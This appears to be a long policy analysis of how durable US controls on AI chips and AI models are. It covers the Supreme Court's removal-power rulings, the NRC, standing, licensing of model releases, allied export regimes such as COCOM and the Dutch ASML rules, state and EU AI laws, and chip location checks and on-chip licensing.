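In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy differences. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this limit on dismissal, and Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

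Protection from dismissal made a commission a separate veto point, because a president who wanted a particular decision had to persuade commissioners who could refuse and keep their jobs. The best evidence that this works comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and did not grow more slowly. But voters who dislike inflation may also be more willing to give a central bank independence, so independence may not explain the whole difference in inflation.

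President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without accusing either of wrongdoing. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can answer to voters for what officials do only if he can remove them. He added that officials freed from a president's control often end up serving members of Congress instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling formally covers only the FTC, but protections at similar agencies are now "on precarious legal footing".

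The same day, the U.S. Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), by five votes to four. The president had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, over alleged mortgage fraud from before she took office. Cook called the allegation "a manufactured pretext" for punishing her votes on interest rates, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*. The Court held that she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond, and that judges could review whether the cause was serious enough. She stayed in office while her case continued. However, Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that a president can still fire a governor by establishing the cause more carefully.

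An AI or export regulator probably couldn't claim the same exception. The majority based it on the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, which private stockholders largely controlled. The history of export controls supports presidential control, since Congress authorised George Washington to impose and lift embargoes himself in 1794. Independence also didn't protect the Second Bank from President Andrew Jackson, who vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832.

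### The nuclear regulator

President Trump took control of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, about a year before the Court confirmed that he could. Congress created the NRC in 1974 because the previous agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its five commissioners serve staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to one party.

In February 2025 the president ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had previously voted in public. Michigan Public (2025) reported that under the new procedure they would vote in closed session, the White House would have up to 90 days to review and change the rule, and the votes would be released only once the rule was final. If the commission and the White House can't agree, the president decides,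 according to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026).

In May 2025 the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations and to review reactor designs within 18 months. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. A White House spokesperson said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). By early 2026 the NRC had lost more than a tenth of its staff. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power.

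In January 2026 the Energy Department dropped its rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", partly to advance its talks with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about looser standards. In July the NRC proposed removing the same principle from its own regulations. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) identified 27 sets of rule changes under the president's order and asked the NRC to justify each one.

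There is a case for the overhaul. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never fully independent, because presidents choose its members and approve its budget. After Congress demanded reform in 2019, commissioners took an average of 270 days over votes that should have taken 18 to 60 days under their own procedures. The NRC (2026) says it is now "built for speed without sacrificing safety". But presidential control has also caused delays. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, and it was still under White House review in February 2026.

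Stein thought other safeguards mattered as much as the commissioners' independence, including an outside committee of experts that reviewed every licence in public. In November 2026 the NRC announced that it would limit the committee's reviews to novel designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change, which may let the experts concentrate on the hardest problems, but fewer decisions will get an outside review.

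The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that accidents are now more likely because an overstretched regulator is under pressure to approve new kinds of reactor quickly. That is plausible, but nobody will know for years, because reactors take a long time to build and accidents are rare. A safety regulator can therefore get worse long before any harm is visible, and the same could be true of an AI regulator.

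According to the article, insurers are likely to raise premiums for reactor operators that manage risk badly. Congress could make AI developers buy insurance too, and a president can't dismiss an insurer. But the law that requires reactor insurance also caps what operators owe after an accident, so premiums don't reflect the full cost of the worst disasters.

### What Congress can still build

BIS was never independent, so *Slaughter* doesn't change its position. But the ruling prevents Congress from moving chip licences to a commission whose members are protected from removal. A new agency that licensed AI models would also exercise executive power over private companies, so a president could fire its members at will.

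Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, pointed out that agencies have lost their independence but kept their powers. "The President can effectively exercise all those powers too", he wrote in a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026). If Congress set up a powerful AI agency hoping it would be independent, it would therefore be giving the agency's powers to the president. Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take them back.

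The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a supermajority for an agency's decisions. If a commission had five members, three from the president's party, a rule requiring four votes would give the minority party a veto. A president could respond by firing the minority members and leaving their seats empty. With only three members left, the commission could do nothing if the law required four votes regardless of vacancies.

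For chips, that deadlock would protect the rule, because a company can't sell without a licence. But developers can release AI models unless someone stops them, so a deadlocked commission couldn't block any release. Congress could require approval before release, but then a president could block all new releases by firing two commissioners.

A safer option is a body that investigates and publishes but has no power to make decisions. *Slaughter* leaves open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power from dismissal. Congress could also place such a body in the legislative branch, like GAO, whose head a president can't dismiss. The body could estimate Chinese chip production or test AI models, and Congress could require BIS to respond to its findings in writing before loosening a control.

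The findings couldn't bind BIS, because in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court barred Congress from giving GAO's head the power to carry out a law. Officials could also withhold data from the body. A legal right to the data would help, though the body might have to go to court to enforce it. Even so, an independent estimate of Huawei's output would have made the H200 decision much easier to judge.

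### Who can go to court

In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court struck down the president's emergency tariffs on most countries, which an educational toy company and other importers had challenged. The president relied on a 1977 law that lets him "regulate" imports and exports in an emergency, but six of the nine justices held that this didn't include the power to impose tariffs. The law uses the same word for imports and exports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so "regulate" could hardly have meant "tax".

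This ruling is the best recent evidence that courts can limit a president's power over trade. But the importers had two advantages that most critics of chip policy lack. They had paid the tariffs themselves, and the dispute was about what a statute meant. On the day of the ruling, the president announced a new global tariff under a different law. That law caps the rate at 15 per cent and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extends it, so the ruling still left him with less power than he had claimed.

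The ruling did not affect Section 232, the basis for the 25 per cent duty on H200s. Its reasoning might help someone challenge the earlier revenue share on H20s, since a power to control exports does not clearly include a power to charge for them. But the obvious plaintiffs, Nvidia and AMD, wanted the licences and so may have little reason to sue.

To sue, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, a requirement lawyers call standing. A company can easily do this when officials tighten a control that restricts it. Standing is harder to establish when officials loosen a control, because the harm is usually a small increase in risk for a very large number of people.

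| Government action | Who is harmed | Can they sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Imposes a tariff | Importers who pay it | Yes |
| Restricts a developer's model | The developer and its customers | Yes, though export law leaves them few grounds |
| Licenses chip sales to China | The public, and perhaps American buyers whose orders are delayed | The public almost certainly can't; a delayed buyer might |
| Stops enforcing a rule | Firms that kept obeying it, and the public | Rarely |
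| Refuses to release records | Whoever asked for them | Yes |

There are partial exceptions. Courts often let a company challenge a decision that helps its competitors. An American cloud company that lost customers to a Chinese rival with H200s might try this, but it probably buys its own chips from Nvidia and so may be reluctant to sue. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over the government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because rising seas were eroding its coast. But in 2023 it ruled that states could not sue to force more immigration arrests, and a state would find it harder to show injury from an AI disaster that hasn't happened than from an eroding coast.

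Congress could get around some of this by paying private citizens to enforce the law. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that these plaintiffs have standing. A similar law could cover chips shipped without a valid licence, so enforcement wouldn't depend only on BIS. But the Justice Department can usually get such suits dismissed, and the suits would do nothing about a licence that officials issued lawfully but for a bad reason.

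Courts can also be too slow. The company that sued over the restrictions on Anthropic's models filed its case a week before Commerce lifted them, and a chip in a Chinese data centre is hard to recover even if a judge later rules that it should not have been exported.

### Licensing models without censoring them

Developers can also argue, as chip exporters cannot, that requiring a licence to release a model restricts free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish two kinds of "prior restraint" (stopping speech in advance). Courts almost always reject bans on publishing particular ideas, but they are more willing to accept permit systems with proper safeguards. Mark and Scher think model weights are probably not protected speech, though the text people produce with a model probably is. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers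 the question unsettled but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights.

The closest precedent also involved export controls. In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to judicial review. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the decision is not binding. But if other judges agreed with the panel, the lack of judicial review that protects BIS when it loosens chip controls could count against the agency when it restricts a model.

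The Supreme Court set out the standard safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, must go to court to make a ban last, and must prove that the ban is justified. A licensing law for AI models could similarly require a published test of dangerous capabilities, a deadline, written reasons and a prompt hearing for the developer. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave a general reason but offered no published test, deadline or prompt hearing.

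A deadline is risky if it lets a developer release a dangerous model because the testers were slow. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure can't keep up with AI, and one solution would be to let a judge approve a short extension. They also argue that only Congress can create such a system, because courts expect clear authority for policies of this importance. Open models may be especially hard to cover. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave only a narrow path for regulating them.

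Officials can avoid all these safeguards by asking instead of ordering, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A developer could challenge such a request under *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech. But the developer would have to sue officials whose goodwill it would need for its next model, and prove that their polite request was really a threat.

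### A conflict-of-interest law with an exception at the top

A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, forbids executive officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. Under the ethics regulations, an official who owns up to $15,000 of a company's shares may work on a matter involving that company. A licensing officer with $20,000 of Nvidia stock would have to sell some of it, get a waiver or stay out of Nvidia's license applications. The statute doesn't cover presidents or vice presidents, so the president, who owned far more, could decide the whole policy.

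A president could remove a conflict of interest by selling the shares that cause it, even though the usual justification for exempting presidents from conflict-of-interest law is that they can't hand the job to someone else. Congress could require presidents to hold only government bonds and broad funds, though a president might challenge the law as an unconstitutional condition on holding the office. A family business such as World Liberty Financial would be much harder to sell than shares.

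For other officials, the law probably works mostly by getting them to sell investments before they take office, which leaves little to prosecute. But it doesn't cover the interests of adult children, and the White House can grant waivers, as it did in 2025 for David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who had investments in both. The Justice Department brings any prosecution, and its leaders answer to the president.

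A separate law requires presidents to report share trades within 45 days. The public learned of the Nvidia purchases in early 2026 from these filings. Disclosure lets voters judge a conflict of interest, but it doesn't stop the president from making the decision.

### Inspectors, records and the suit over the secret framework

Inspectors general investigate misconduct inside their own departments and can see records that outsiders can't. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them without notice. In September a judge ruled that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued, partly because the president could give notice and fire them again. Notice alone is therefore weak protection, although a longer notice period would give an inspector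 time to finish and publish an investigation.

The Freedom of Information Act avoids the problem of standing, because anyone can request government records and sue if an agency withholds them. On September 1, 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan advocacy group, sued four government bodies to obtain the White House's framework on AI models (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also wants to know which companies are taking part and what legal authority the framework rests on. The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

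The group has a reasonable case, because officials have admitted that parts of the framework are unclassified. But the act has exceptions for classified material and internal deliberations, and agencies can delay for months or years. The act is also much less useful for chips, because export law keeps licence applications confidential unless officials have a reason to release them. Congress could change that by requiring BIS to publish each licence after a short delay unless officials have a reason to keep it secret.

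The evidence on whether exposure changes policy is mixed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published its licensing records three days after BIS released the November rule on remote access, so the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed explains the rule better than the records do. The administration also set no new limits on H200 sales after the records came out.

Still, the scandal became a political problem only because journalists reported it. Senator Tim Scott endorsed the chip bills two weeks after the committee published its records. The records may have helped persuade him, although senators had been working on the bills since the summer. If the records did help, disclosure had more influence on Congress than on the officials whose decisions it revealed.

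## Do allied controls, other governments' laws and technical locks hold better?

An American president can dismiss regulators and rewrite export rules, but has no such power over a Dutch trade minister or the attorney general of California. Requiring a foreign government's consent to loosen a rule adds a veto point the president doesn't control. As with domestic veto points, this helps only if the foreign government decides independently. The Cold War provides a long record of how allies behaved.

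### COCOM and the unanimity rule

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, began work in Paris in January 1950. The United States and its allies used it to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, COCOM was not based on a treaty, and members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. They kept common lists of embargoed goods. A company that wanted to sell a listed item asked its own government to seek an exception, and any member could stop the sale by objecting.

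Members rarely objected. In 1977 they turned down 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The United States also made almost two-fifths of that year's requests, probably because so many requests involved computers, in which it led the world. Its allies refused none of its requests between 1974 and 1977, but it withdrew 12 of its own requests in 1976 and 1977, perhaps because an ally had complained in private.

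So the veto mostly let Washington restrain its allies. American officials may have screened their own exporters so strictly that the allies had little left to refuse. But a committee with this record might not have done much in December 2025, when the United States itself wanted to sell.

COCOM had no legal force, yet it lasted more than 40 years. Members could override a refusal by claiming a "national interest" exception, but did so only about 12 times in the first 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. American aid held COCOM together at first. That leverage was gone by the late 1970s, but West German officials still considered the committee necessary, and even its French critics agreed that nobody should sell weapons to the Soviet bloc.

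Unanimity also made old rules hard to drop. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, from the 1980s, recommended keeping unanimity for adding goods to the list but not for removing them. A single objection could keep an obsolete item under control, and the other members might then accept the rule officially but enforce it loosely. The study also suggested that some items come off the list automatically unless members justified them again.

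After the Soviet Union collapsed, COCOM's members accepted an American proposal to end it, according to the US House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, lets each member decide what to sell. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) explains that a member may even sell goods that another has refused to sell, a practice called undercutting. If the goods are sensitive and essentially identical to ones refused in the previous three years, the seller must notify the other members within 60 days. In 1999 the United States proposed a ban on undercutting, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

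Any member could block a sale under COCOM, but Wassenaar leaves each country to decide for itself. American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*, a trade-magazine column, reports that in the mid to late 1990s the United States refused nearly half of the licence applications to sell machine tools to Chinese buyers, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. American toolmakers had lost those sales, so the column is hardly neutral, but this is what one would expect when nobody has a veto.

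### What Japan and the Netherlands decide for themselves

No committee like COCOM covers AI chips or the machines that make them. In January 2023 the Biden administration persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to join its controls on chipmaking equipment. Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding", according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

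Japan's licence requirement took effect that July. It covers exports to every country, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the Japanese government denied it was aligning with the United States. Japan's rules are narrower than the American ones. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* explains that the trade ministry can ask an exporter to report when a buyer re-exports a machine, but can't penalise an exporter who agrees to report and then doesn't. Japanese engineers who live abroad are allowed to help Chinese chip factories in ways that Americans aren't, and Tokyo would have to amend a statute to stop them.

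The Dutch government has required licences for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines since September 2023. These machines use older technology than ASML's extreme-ultraviolet ones but can still make fairly advanced chips. A year later the government added two more models. The trade minister at the time, Reinette Klever, said this was "for reasons of security", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). But the US government had already blocked sales of both models to Chinese customers, which it could do because ASML uses American suppliers. According to Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US*, the rules stayed the same and only the regulator changed.

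In December 2024, BIS claimed authority over more chipmaking equipment produced outside the United States (Covington, 2024). It exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but it could withdraw that exemption with another rule. The MATCH Act, which Congress may attach to the defence bill, would put more pressure on allies that don't tighten their controls.

The Dutch government opposes the bill. In written answers to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026), trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma wrote that every country is responsible for its own export law. Dutch officials judge each application on its merits under an EU regulation that singles out no country. In November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. The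 Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has a lot at stake because it expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, or about €2.3 billion in a quarter like its last one.

Chinese buyers can now get many ASML machines only if neither the Dutch nor the US government blocks the sale, which is close to a double veto. If the Dutch wanted to allow a sale and the US didn't, the US could use its control over American parts to block it. Nobody has tested the opposite case, in which the US lifts a control and the Dutch keep theirs. The dispute over the MATCH Act gives little reason for confidence that they would, because the Dutch are using their independence to resist stricter rules.

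The double veto also doesn't cover finished chips. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government had a say in the H200 decision. The MIT Center for International Studies points out that allies do have leverage, because AI chips depend on equipment and memory they make. South Korea, for instance, might try to keep its memory out of chips bound for China. But it would lose sales and annoy the US government by defending a rule the US had dropped.

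### The Nexperia bargain

Allies also trade their own controls. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of goods to take the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and appliances, not AI chips. Karremans said he feared that its technology and production would leave Europe.

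The United States had just announced its affiliates rule, which covered Nexperia because Wingtech was on the Entity List. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. Karremans denied acting under American pressure.

China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of the company's chips, and carmakers on several continents ran short of chips. Some shipments later resumed, and on November 19, after talks with Beijing, Karremans suspended his 50-day-old order as a gesture of goodwill.

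This reversal was only partly driven by a deal. Karremans had used a law meant to keep goods available, and the talks helped to restore the supply of chips. But they did not obviously address his fear that technology would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court had separately suspended the chief executive, a decision the minister could not trade away in talks with Beijing. The suspension stayed in force after Karremans backed down.

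### State and European laws as a backstop

Developers of AI models also face rules that no American president can repeal by order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as the federal reporting rule that President Trump revoked. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of models that pose systemic risks to test them and reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

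A company is unlikely to write one safety framework for Californians and a weaker one for everyone else. If California repealed its law, New York's and the EU's laws would still require much of the same work. To escape the duties altogether, a company would have to persuade officials in several places who answer to different voters.

The state laws have limited reach, though. They mostly require developers to disclose and manage risks, and they give no state official the power to approve a release. States also can't run their own export policy, so none could have stopped the H200 licences.

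In December 2025, four days after negotiators in Congress left a ban on state AI laws out of the defence bill, President Trump issued an executive order against such laws. The order doesn't override any state law, the law firm DWT (2025) explains. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws. Commerce had to include laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment. That First Amendment argument could threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The order also told agencies to use federal funding, including money for broadband, as leverage over states.

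DWT expected the administration to struggle in court on at least some of these points, because Congress had passed no AI law that could override the states' laws. It thought requirements for testing and documentation would be easier to defend than rules about what a model may say. But it also warned of an "enforcement chill", in which states keep their laws but apply them less. The order didn't stop New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, from signing the RAISE Act about a week later. But ordinary state politics had weakened the bill, as she had first got legislators to agree to bring it closer to California's milder law.

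The EU delayed a different part of its law, the duties for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or policing. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member governments agreed. The amendment took effect six days before the deadline and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

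The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That reason is sensible but unrelated to whether the risk had fallen, so the postponement fails the strictest test of durability. American officials had also been pressing for looser European digital rules. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked looser rules to lower steel and aluminium tariffs, but he did so a few days after the Commission proposed the delay, too late to explain the proposal. Changing the AI Act took eight months and the consent of two institutions, compared with 38 days for the H200 rule. However, the Commission itself supervises the largest models, so it could enforce the rules leniently for a company without a vote.

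### Checking where a chip is

A technical check could show whether an exported chip is still where its buyer promised to keep it. This would help against smuggling. The simplest method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
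3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the round trip takes a time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds of being asked, it can't be more than about 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A careful inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 50% faster, in case the operator had a radio link.

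A cheat can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply can prove that a chip is near Singapore. A late reply can't prove that a chip is in China, because the connection might just be bad. The method also can't tell which side of a border a nearby chip is on, and it fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in another device.

Nvidia has developed a version of this. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that customers install a program that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from how long it takes to reach Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, now generally available, uses a similar program to send data on chips to the cloud. Nvidia says the service keeps an inventory, raises alerts about faults, and offers attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip and its software are genuine.

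Nvidia designed the service to help customers run their data centres efficiently, and installation is optional. Tom's Hardware points out that this limits its use against smugglers, who can choose not to install it. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a vendor's guide, says the service can monitor Hopper chips but offers attestation only for newer ones. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so attestation, the strongest check, is unavailable for the chips that BIS licensed for China.

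The software can't disable a chip. "There is no kill switch", Nvidia told CNBC in a statement that Vietnam Star reproduces. Nvidia has commercial reasons to stress this, since Chinese officials had questioned the company about alleged security flaws in the H20.

### Locks on the chip and who holds the keys

On-chip licensing would go further by making a chip's performance depend on a regulator's permission. The manufacturer would build the chip to recognise the regulator's digital signature. The regulator would send a signed licence for that specific chip, allowing a certain number of operations or months of use. A protected counter would track what remained, and when the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until it received a new licence. A regulator that found a chip in the wrong place could slow or stop it by refusing to renew its licence, which no export rule can do once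 a chip has left the country.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Available, but optional | The customer, by removing the program, or Nvidia, by ending the service |
| Compulsory security checks on exported chips | Proposed in the Chip Security Act | Congress by repeal, or the Commerce Department by not enforcing the law |
| On-chip licences with one key | Proposed | Whoever holds the signing key |
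| On-chip licences with shared keys | Proposed | A large enough group of key holders |

If the Commerce Department held the only key, on-chip licensing would be no more durable than American policy. A president who had agreed to a deal could have officials sign unlimited licences for a favoured buyer within minutes, and nobody outside would need to know. The key would also make threats more effective, because officials could slow a foreign data centre without sending an inspector.

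Several governments could hold parts of the key instead. Sastry and colleagues discussed a similar lock for risky training runs. Suppose each of five governments would agree to a bad exemption half the time, and would approve a legitimate renewal on time in 95 per cent of cases. If they decide independently, the number of signatures required has a large effect:

| Signatures required | Chance that a bad exemption succeeds | Chance that a legitimate renewal fails |
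|---|---|---|
| One government holds the only key | 50% | 5% |
| Three of five | 50% | 0.1% |
| Four of five | 19% | 2% |
| All five | 3% | 23% |

In this illustrative example, sharing a key isn't enough by itself. A simple majority gives no extra protection against bad exemptions. Unanimity protects well but would leave almost a quarter of honest customers waiting. If Washington could pressure the other four governments into agreeing, the chance of a bad exemption would return to roughly what it was with a single key. That is a serious worry, since America's allies in COCOM refused none of its requests from 1974 to 1977.

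This protection would burden other governments, because a country that bought such chips would have to accept that foreign officials could shut down its hospitals' or its army's computers. Many would refuse, or buy from Huawei. A hacker who stole enough keys, or found a flaw in the lock, might shut down thousands of chips at once. A location check is much less dangerous, because someone who broke it could falsify location reports but not control the chips.

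Published records would require less trust. A chip could accept a licence only if it came with proof that the regulator had entered it in a public log that nobody can secretly edit. One government could still grant a bad exemption, but it couldn't hide it. With such a log, reporters could have learned how many chips BIS had approved for China without waiting for a congressional committee. Rivals could also use the log to see how much compute each buyer had, so governments would probably insist on publishing only totals or delaying the details.
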